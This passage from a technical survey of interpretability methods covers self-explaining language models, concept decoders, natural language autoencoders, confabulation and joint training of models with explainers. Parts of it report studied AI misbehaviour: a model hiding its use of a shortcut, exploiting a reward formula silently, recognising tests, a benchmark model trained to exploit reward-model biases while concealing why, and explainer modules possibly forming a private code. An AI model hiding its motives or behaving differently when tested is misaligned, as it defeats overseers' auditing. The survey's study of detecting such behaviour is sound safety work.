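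DeepFaith's speed is a real gain, but its faithfulness results are weaker evidence than they look. Its training examples were selected with the same ten metrics used to evaluate it, and four of those metrics measure the correlation that the second loss rewards. The high scores therefore show that the training worked, but are weaker evidence of faithfulness in any other sense. Additive scores also can't express some simple rules. In the earlier toy predictor, min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1, only removing both changes the output. The best possible scores are equal, and they reach a correlation of only 0.82 over the four possible removals (counting the empty one). A reader would learn from them that both inputs matter, but not that either alone is enough.

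Once trained, the explainer takes only the input and runs without querying the predictor. If someone updates the predictor, the explainer will keep explaining the old version until it is retrained.

### Does a model explain itself best?

A language model can serve as an explainer that takes in activations and answers in words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to answer three types of question about a fixed target model:

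- What kind of text activates a given direction in the target's activation space? The explainer receives the direction in place of a word's embedding and learns from published descriptions of SAE features.
- How would the output change if one activation came from a different sentence? For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" with an activation copied from "Rome is the capital of".
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint at the end?

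An existing procedure supplies the correct answer to each question, and the explainer learns to predict it without running the procedure. The researchers tested whether a copy of the target model does this better than another model. The table shows their results for descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column shows agreement with the published descriptions. The right-hand column shows results for whole activations, which the explainers never saw in training. Its scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and they show how well a description predicts where the activation pattern occurs.

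| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained mapping between the two models' activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy was also more accurate on the other questions. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of an activation swap 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. For removed hints, the figures were 83% and 58%. Without fine-tuning, Qwen scored 5% and 9% on the two tasks, so it needed fine-tuning to explain itself accurately.

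Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. The table suggests a plainer description. Llama-3-8B has different weights from the target and does equally well, and the 70-billion-parameter model recovers much of its deficit once a mapping translates the target's activations into its own. So what seems to help is having activations arranged like the target's, as the researchers themselves suggest. In the hint experiment, a copy may have another advantage, because it can answer the question without the hint and will often arrive at the target's answer. None of this requires a model to observe its own workings. Strictly speaking, the explainer also stops being the target as soon as fine-tuning changes its weights. (Fine-tuning the predictor itself to give reasons is a different method, because it changes the model people use.)

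A model closely related to the one being explained is still the sensible choice of explainer, and it needs less data. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final agreement score, while the Qwen explainer reached 35% of its own. But an explainer trained on SAE descriptions learns to reproduce that kind of description, and SAE descriptions also score well on random networks. The questions about swaps and hints give a stronger training signal because every correct answer comes from an actual intervention.

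### Predictive concept decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, wanted a training signal that didn't depend on earlier explanation methods, so they had the explainer predict text. Their predictor is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the explainer has two parts. An encoder reads the activation a at each token (a word or piece of a word) from a middle layer, scores it against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 highest scores:

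$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}).$$

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives a′ and a question but not the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that help with many questions. A reader can inspect the concepts behind any answer.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. Each passage has a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the prefix and middle, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle, and the decoder predicts the suffix one token at a time. The training target is the actual suffix; using Llama's own prediction as the target worked slightly worse. This stage therefore teaches the explainer to predict the coming text from Llama's activations, which isn't quite the same as predicting how Llama will behave. The researchers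 then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status.

The researchers compared training budgets of 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. In the 72-million run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being selected, until the researchers added a loss that pushed unused concepts towards activations they nearly matched. Below 36 million tokens, the concepts had better description scores than SAE features trained on the same text. With more data, SAEs with 50 active features overtook them, and the concepts' scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens. The researchers used the 72-million version for everything else.

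The decoder roughly matched LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads whole activations, on user traits left out of training (gender and age). The decoder did poorly when a frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaced the jointly trained encoder. So joint training can help even when the model being explained stays fixed, because the encoder learns to select what the decoder can use.

In the most persuasive application, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it hadn't memorised, such as the 9,950th, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder, which read activations from the same prompt, revealed the hint far more often. The researchers also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When a jailbreak set the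 request inside a dream, the decoder identified the harmful request about half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. But on another jailbreak, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success, so the limit that makes the explanation readable had also kept out most of the relevant information.

Some of the decoder's claims are hard to check. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually mention the user's safety. But when the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts also mentioned legal contexts. This agreement is weak evidence, because the question itself suggests self-interest as an answer and the description also covers full stops and references to future events.

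The decoder's explanation of why Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.9 has better evidence. The decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, date concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates. The intervention provides causal evidence, which the first two findings can't because they are both readings of the same activations.

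### Natural language autoencoders

Asking an explainer a question can suggest an answer to it, and limits what it can find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used neither a question nor a fixed list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the first, the text must have carried much of the information in the first.

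Three copies of one language model take part. The target stays frozen and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The verbaliser writes the text, and the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to that one, reads it. A training step goes as follows:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers take its activation h at one token and scale it to length 1.
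2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which h replaces the embedding of one special token. It writes several alternative explanations z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads each z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. The reconstructor's weights move to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. The verbaliser's weights move to make explanations with smaller errors more likely.

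The last step uses reinforcement learning because ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the choice of individual words. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point so that its text stays readable.

A plain copy of the target model is a poor starting point. It has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be processing at the end of each, then trained both modules on these descriptions before reinforcement learning. Claude could only guess at the target's processing, so the explanations start out as imitations of plausible guesses.

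The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

### What the explanations helped auditors find

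Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain, a reader of the explanations did better as NLA training went on, though some gains were small. On text classification, the reader's score with the Opus NLA rose only from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing NLAs but can't show that an NLA reveals anything the text doesn't.

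Interventions give better evidence. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, it tends to end with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. About half the time, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house".

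This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids that problem. A prompt asked for an odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and used the result to steer Opus, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention any number, so it probably changed something that the choice of number depends on.

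Anthropic also used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the model answered, sometimes before any obvious cue, as if the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

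The auditors also looked for signs that Opus recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on real conversations. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered Opus towards or away from representing a test.

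These rates are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly Opus suspected anything, because checking more tokens would raise them. They can also be too low. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus openly mentioned being tested.

The auditing benchmark used a version of Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. The model was trained on synthetic documents about an invented research paper, from which it learned that the models used to score AI answers share 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit most of these preferences while hiding why. An AI auditor won if it discovered the motive. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, while auditors without one won under 3% of the time, even with SAEs. NLAs also raised win rates when auditors could search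 all the training data. They gave no benefit when auditors could search only the pretraining texts, where the documents about the invented paper were easy to find, and they didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not the motive behind them.

The compute required limits all these uses. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is hundreds of tokens long, so auditors can apply the NLA to selected parts of a long transcript but not to every token.

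### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain confident claims with no basis, which researchers call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method. However, they could check only claims about the input text, and auditors care most about claims concerning the model's processing.

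In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for public models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. These figures overstate how often the explanations are wrong about the activation, since an activation may contain a guess about what comes next that the text so far doesn't support. But such guesses don't account for many of the errors. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name, and the explanation gave three different wrong names.

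Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three public models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and automated judges, which may explain why their results differ. Neither team found that better reconstruction makes the claims more reliable.

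A bit of geometry explains why. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a typical reconstruction misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the explanation moves the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. For small angles like these, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new error of roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06.$$

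The error grows by about 0.06 degrees, the same increase the paper measured for fluent explanations with one false claim. Substituting the explanation of a different activation adds almost 24 degrees. The reconstruction score is therefore useful for checking whether an explanation belongs to this activation, but hardly useful for checking whether any one sentence in it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more general point that a sentence can contain enough information to recover an activation while saying something false about what that activation does.

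Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, so it depended mostly on the general topic. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less well than the topic. The verbaliser may therefore be inventing details partly because the activation doesn't contain them.

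An NLA's initial training has a lasting effect on which details it invents. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an NLA from entirely implausible descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The plausibility of an ordinary NLA's explanations therefore depends heavily on Claude's original guesses, and is poor evidence that the explanations are right.

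Lek and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this to east or west. The reconstructor has to give one answer, and its smallest possible average error is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert,$$

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the correct explanation earns no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. Ruling out north and south now helps. Unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus, and the explanations stayed about as useful overall. Most claims still lacked support, because the new reward doesn't require truth either.

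### Could the two modules invent a private code?

The verbaliser and reconstructor train on each other's output, so they could develop a code that only they can use. "The text mentions a king" might come to mean something unrelated to kings. This closely resembles encoding, in which a selector's choice of inputs reveals the answer. The risk showed up in early experiments without the initial training, where some of Anthropic's NLAs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up.

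Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their sentences and translating them into French. These changes should destroy any information carried by odd word choices or sentence order, but they caused only small drops in reconstruction quality, and the drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims reduced quality much more. The researchers attribute this to lost information, which is reasonable, but contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of the information the reconstructor used may well have come from false statements.

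Rewording can't rule out such a code, since a French translation of a false claim makes the same false claim. Dingeto used a stricter test on small models that read invented stories and marketplace listings, where he knew every fact. He trained a separate reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's output and checked whether it relied on the same claims. In all five ordinary training runs, the original verbaliser and reconstructor had developed codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depended on. On the coded facts, 53% to 89% of claims affected the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% affected the independent one. True claims still affected both, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

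His models were tiny and their texts followed templates, so these results don't show that the large NLAs use codes. In the released Qwen NLA, he instead found vague explanations with invented details. Lin and Chanin, who host two of Anthropic's NLAs on the website Neuronpedia, asked other researchers in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) for tests that an NLA can't easily game. An independent reconstructor is a good candidate. Because the target model is frozen, a code would corrupt only the explanations, not the activations they describe, so researchers could discard the NLA and train another.

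## Does training the model alongside its explainer make explanations more faithful?

Training the model and the explainer together usually makes them agree more often. But some of this improvement, and in one experiment most of it, comes from the model changing to fit the explainer. Whether that helps depends on whether the reader wants to explain this changed model or the one that would have been trained without the explainer.

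### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly, without a separate explainer. This is the best-known argument for building readability into training. Rudin holds that black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret, are usually unnecessary and that explanations of them are unreliable.

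Rudin argues that any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would reproduce the whole model, and people could then use it instead of the model. If an explainer agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones.

An explainer can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

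A partial explanation can be entirely true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. For example, Rudin reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which is useful to know even though nobody could compute a score from it. The race example is harder to answer, because ProPublica's mistake would have remained even if its linear model had matched every COMPAS score.

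Rudin argues that black boxes are often unnecessary, citing a short list of rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

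COMPAS, though, is better evidence against secret models than against complicated ones. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either rule would matter most where good readable models are common.

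### Why a readable model might exist

Rudin expects them to be common because of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If $L$ measures error and $f^*$ is the best model in a class $F$, the Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good:

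$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that it does, but only under particular assumptions about the models.

Many simpler models can match a complicated one when the data are noisy. If chance partly decides who is arrested again, for example, the complicated model has little extra to learn. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs that, in specific cases, noisy data tend to produce many good models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the broader claim that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes.

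*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as an easy way to check whether a readable model is worth searching for. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

The evidence is weaker for images, where individual pixels mean little to a person. Rudin's main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But people can follow only the last step, in which the network adds up the similarities, because a deep network still computes each similarity in a way that nobody can easily follow.

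Other readable designs have done worse. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) multiplies learned attributes by weights that it also computes from the input, then adds up the results. When Parekh and colleagues tested SENN on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it classified 77.8% correctly, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary network, although their architectures also differed. On QuickDraw, a set of doodles, SENN matched the ordinary network, but shuffling each doodle's attribute values lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The attributes that were supposed to explain SENN's answers had almost no effect on them, presumably because the weights already contained the information needed to classify the doodles.

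Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, point out that post-hoc explainers systematically disagree about the same model. They call for neural networks with readable architectures rather than a return to simple models.

### Equally accurate models can disagree

The Rashomon effect also explains why equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions, which *Can we Agree?* (2023) treats as an obstacle to drawing reliable knowledge from a model. If many models fit well, it is unclear which one to interpret. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) adds that combining them may not help, because there may also be many equally good combinations. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) argues that the problem is worse for models with many adjustable weights, such as large neural networks.

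This is mainly a problem for scientists who want to use a model to learn about the world. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected a loan application only needs to explain that model, even if many others would also have fitted the data.

If the bank replaces that model with a readable one, the new model may be just as accurate overall but refuse different people. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* notes that good models can differ in their predictions for individuals and in their fairness. The new model's reasons therefore don't explain the old refusals. Joint training has the same drawback because it also produces a new model.

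### The toy model moves towards its explainer

The toy case from the start of the discussion, with the target $x_1 + 0.5\,x_1x_2$ and a linear explainer, illustrates this precisely. Joint training at λ = 1 left the explainer at $x_1$ but halved the model's interaction weight. This cut the squared disagreement between them from 0.25 to 0.0625 and raised the task error from zero to 0.0625.

If a researcher compares the jointly trained explainer with the original model, the disagreement is still 0.25. In terms of distance (the square root of these errors), the original model is 0.5 away from the explainer, and the new model lies halfway between them. For any λ, the two distances are

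$$\text{new model to explainer} = \frac{0.5}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{new model to original} = \frac{0.5\,\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

and they always add up to 0.5. Raising λ slides the model towards the explainer without revealing anything more about the original. A better agreement score after joint training is therefore no evidence of a better account of the original model. It does count in favour of the explanation if people are going to use the new model.

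Joint training looks better when a readable model fits the data perfectly. Suppose the data include a third input, $x_3$, that always equals $x_1x_2$. Then $x_1 + 0.5\,x_3$ makes no errors, and a linear explainer can describe it exactly, which is the situation Rudin hopes for. But the same explainer agrees perfectly with the original model, which never uses $x_3$. Agreement on the data therefore can't show which of the two models is being explained, just as it couldn't show whether COMPAS used race. Changing $x_3$ alone would show this, because only one model's output would change.

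### How much of the improvement comes from the model?

An experiment by Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, comes close to repeating the toy calculation on real data. Their predictor was a factorisation machine, which learns how pairs of inputs interact, and their explainer was a sparse logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. They tried two ways of training them:

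- In "co-hoc" training, both models learn the task while a penalty pushes their outputs together.
- In "pre-hoc" training, the explainer learns the task first and then stays fixed, and the penalty pushes only the predictor.

In pre-hoc training, the predictor adapts to a fixed explainer, which is the reverse of post-hoc explanation. If this training makes the predictor and explainer agree more, the predictor must have changed.

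The researchers used two sets of film ratings (MovieLens 100k and 1M) and a set of home-equity credit applications (HELOC). They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and also used AUC to measure how well the predictor's and explainer's outputs agree.

| | MovieLens 100k | MovieLens 1M | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: explainer alone | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.762 |
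| Accuracy: ordinary predictor | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.770 |
| Accuracy: pre-hoc predictor | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.770 |
| Accuracy: co-hoc predictor | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| Agreement: ordinary | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.773 |
| Agreement: pre-hoc | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.845 |
| Agreement: co-hoc | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.857 |

Co-hoc training gave the highest agreement on all three datasets, but pre-hoc training achieved 86 to 89% of that improvement with a fixed explainer. So making the predictor more like a logistic regression was enough to get most of the improvement.

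The baseline was also easy to beat. The ordinary predictor and the explainer had each learned from the true labels, and the explainer was never fitted to the predictor. A real post-hoc explainer would have learned to imitate the predictor's outputs, which might have closed part of the gap without changing the predictor. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty works, but not that joint training beats post-hoc explanation.

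On MovieLens 1M, pre-hoc training with a stronger penalty (λ = 1) raised agreement to 0.986, but the predictor's accuracy fell to 0.790, barely above the explainer's 0.788. With so small a difference, there was little reason to keep the predictor, since a lender or court could use the readable model directly, as Rudin recommends.

On HELOC, accuracy rose along with agreement, and the co-hoc predictor was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, but this gain may be an accident of training. With λ at only 0.01, co-hoc training should produce nearly the same predictor as ordinary training, yet its accuracy was 0.759 instead of 0.770, an unexplained gap almost three times the claimed gain. The HELOC data come from the FICO competition that Rudin cites, and here too the readable model's accuracy was less than one percentage point below the black box's.

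### The same explainer, trained jointly and post hoc

Parekh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training FLINT's explainer, which condenses activations into attributes, both jointly with a predictor and on an ordinary, frozen one. They also fitted VIBI, a post-hoc method that picks out patches of the image, to both the jointly trained and the ordinary predictors. The table gives all results as percentages. Agreement means the explainer and its own predictor choose the same class.

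| | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (photos) | QuickDraw (doodles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: ordinary predictor | 98.9 | 90.4 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| Accuracy: jointly trained predictor | 98.9 | 90.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| FLINT agreement: post-hoc | 98.6 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| FLINT agreement: joint | 98.7 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| VIBI agreement: ordinary predictor | 95.8 | 88.4 | 64.2 | 78.0 |
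| VIBI agreement: jointly trained predictor | 96.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 | 78.6 |

Joint training reduced accuracy by almost nothing, which supports the idea that a network can become easier to explain without predicting worse. In single runs on harder tasks, with 100 kinds of object and 200 kinds of bird, the jointly trained predictors were also within 0.3 points of the accuracy of ordinary ones.

The effect on agreement is less impressive. Joint training made almost no difference on digits and doodles, and it lowered agreement by 1.3 points on clothes. The only clear gain was 4.1 points on photographs, but that comparison wasn't equal because the post-hoc version gave half as much weight to matching the predictor's output. At the full weight, its attributes had turned into little more than labels for single classes. Joint training may have avoided this problem, which would be an advantage, but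 one dataset isn't enough to establish that.

VIBI did at most 1.3 points better on the jointly trained predictors, so joint training did not make them much easier to match for an explainer other than FLINT's own.

The choice of layer mattered far more. On QuickDraw, the jointly trained explainer agreed with the predictor 78% of the time when it read the ninth convolutional layer, 86% with the thirteenth and 96% with the sixteenth. An explainer that reads a later layer has less of the computation left to imitate, but it also explains less of it, and at the end of the network the attributes became trivial again. High agreement can therefore mean that the explainer left out the part of the computation most worth explaining.

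Joint training may help more when the explanation has to be very short. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, explained predictions by pointing to training examples that the network treats as similar. Their predictor and explainer share every layer except the last. If $f(x)$ stands for the activations just before that layer, the explainer computes

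$$h(x) = r\Big(\sum_n \alpha_n\, f(x_n)^\top f(x)\Big),$$

where $x_n$ is a training example, $\alpha_n$ holds its influence on each class and $r$ turns scores into probabilities. The inner product measures how similar the network finds the two inputs. A penalty pushes most influences to zero, so that a person has only a few examples to look at.

The experiments compared joint training with using the same explainer on a frozen, pretrained network, across four small datasets and ten random splits of each. With few examples to draw on, the explainers for the frozen network often disagreed with it. Joint training gave much better agreement at comparable accuracy. Increasing λ generally raised agreement further and lowered accuracy, as in the toy case.

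They also tried using the example-based explainer as the predictor. The two then agreed by definition, but accuracy dropped. Keeping a more flexible predictor beside the readable explainer was therefore worthwhile on these tasks, which is some evidence against Rudin's advice to use the readable model alone. The drop may reflect a weakness of explanations built from a handful of examples more than a weakness of readable models in general.

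Iwata and Yoshikawa call their agreement score "faithfulness", but it measures only how often the predictor and explainer choose the same class. If both answered "cat" for every image, they would get a perfect score. The accuracy term in the loss discourages this, but it doesn't ensure that the predictor bases its answers on the examples shown as explanations. A better test would be to remove those examples from the training data and check whether the predictor's answers change.

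### Adapting a model that already exists

Joint training usually starts from scratch, and nothing keeps the result close to any earlier model. Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) starts with a trained network and penalises departures from it. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) introduced DiET in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*. They traced many bad attributions to another form of the missing-word problem, in which a network may react when someone erases an irrelevant part of an image, such as the sky behind a camel.

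Training the network to ignore such erasures would help, but nobody knows beforehand which parts are irrelevant. DiET therefore copies the network and alternates between finding those parts and adapting the copy:

1. For each training image, search for a small set of pixels that keeps the copy's output nearly unchanged when a plain colour replaces everything else.
2. Round the result so that it either keeps or drops each pixel.
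3. Adjust the copy's weights to make its output on the reduced image match its output on the full image, while keeping the latter close to the original network's output.
4. Repeat with fewer pixels.

If $f_b$ is the original network, $f_v$ the copy and $x_s$ the reduced image, the weight update in step 3 minimises

$$\lVert f_v(x) - f_v(x_s)\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert f_b(x) - f_v(x)\rVert_1.$$

Ordinary joint training lacks the second term. In the experiments, which used this term, the copy chose the same class as the original on at least 99.5% of test images in all three datasets.

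To test the attributions on images where they knew the right answer, the researchers added a faint patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray in a dataset of healthy lungs and pneumonia. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied on the patch. They then scored each attribution by dividing the area it shared with the patch by the total area the two covered. DiET scored 0.82. The best of four gradient-based methods scored 0.53, and the other three scored below 0.05.

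This is better evidence than an agreement score, because an intervention had already established what the original network used. A second dataset, with a large digit among small distracting ones, is less informative because every pixel of the large digit was treated as the correct explanation, and a network may need only some of them. On that dataset, DiET scored 0.46, the best gradient method 0.39, and a network designed to be readable 0.47.

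DiET also worked on networks trained to give misleading explanations. When the researchers trained new networks to be explained, with gradients that pointed to an empty corner of the image, the best gradient method's X-ray score fell to 0.004, while DiET's fell only to 0.63.

Madsen and colleagues proposed training on inputs with missing parts, but Bhalla and colleagues found that it matters which parts are missing, at least for images of digits. They erased everything except the correct pixels and measured how much each network's output changed. The average change was 0.107 for the original network, 0.027 for DiET's copy and 0.167 for a network trained on randomly erased pixels. Random erasure during training made the result worse, perhaps because it also removed pixels that the network needed.

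DiET provably finds exactly the parts of the input that predict the label, assuming that the network predicts as well as possible and that the image contains no redundant evidence. If there is redundant evidence, the smallest sufficient set can mislead. For example, the earlier toy predictor min(1, x₁ + x₂) rejects an applicant if either of two remarks is damaging enough. When both inputs equal 1, DiET's search would keep one remark and drop the other. The reader would learn that this remark is enough for a rejection, but not that removing it would leave the rejection in place.

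Adapting a network this way takes fairly little data. A copy adapted on 1,500 unlabelled digit images was 96.2% accurate with 90% of the pixels erased, compared with 97.7% for a copy adapted on the full training set. An organisation could adapt its existing model and deploy the copy, so that the attributions describe the model in use.

Explanations learned from an adapted copy of a network may not describe the original, because two networks can give the same answers on 99.5% of images and still compute them differently. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether DiET's explanations apply to the original network by erasing the pixels that DiET ranked as unimportant and running the original on what was left. DiET's rankings generally preserved the original's accuracy better than gradient-based ones.

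## Can a jointly trained explainer pass the answer through the explanation itself?

DiET runs a separate search on each image to find the parts that are enough for the network's answer. A faster approach jointly trains a selector network, which picks such parts in one pass, and a predictor, which receives only those parts. Because the selector receives the whole input, joint training can turn its choice of parts into a code for the answer. The explanation can then be unfaithful even though the predictor receives only the selected parts.

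### How a selector and a predictor train together

Lei and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2016 for text, calling it rationale extraction. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes it as a two-step procedure in which one network extracts a few words (the rationale) and another classifies the text from those words alone. L2X and INVASE, both from 2018, extend the idea to other kinds of input.

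In each system, the selector turns an input x into a mask s, a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts to show. A function m(x, s) keeps the marked parts and puts a blank value in place of the others. The predictor then gives a probability for each possible label y. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective in a form equivalent to

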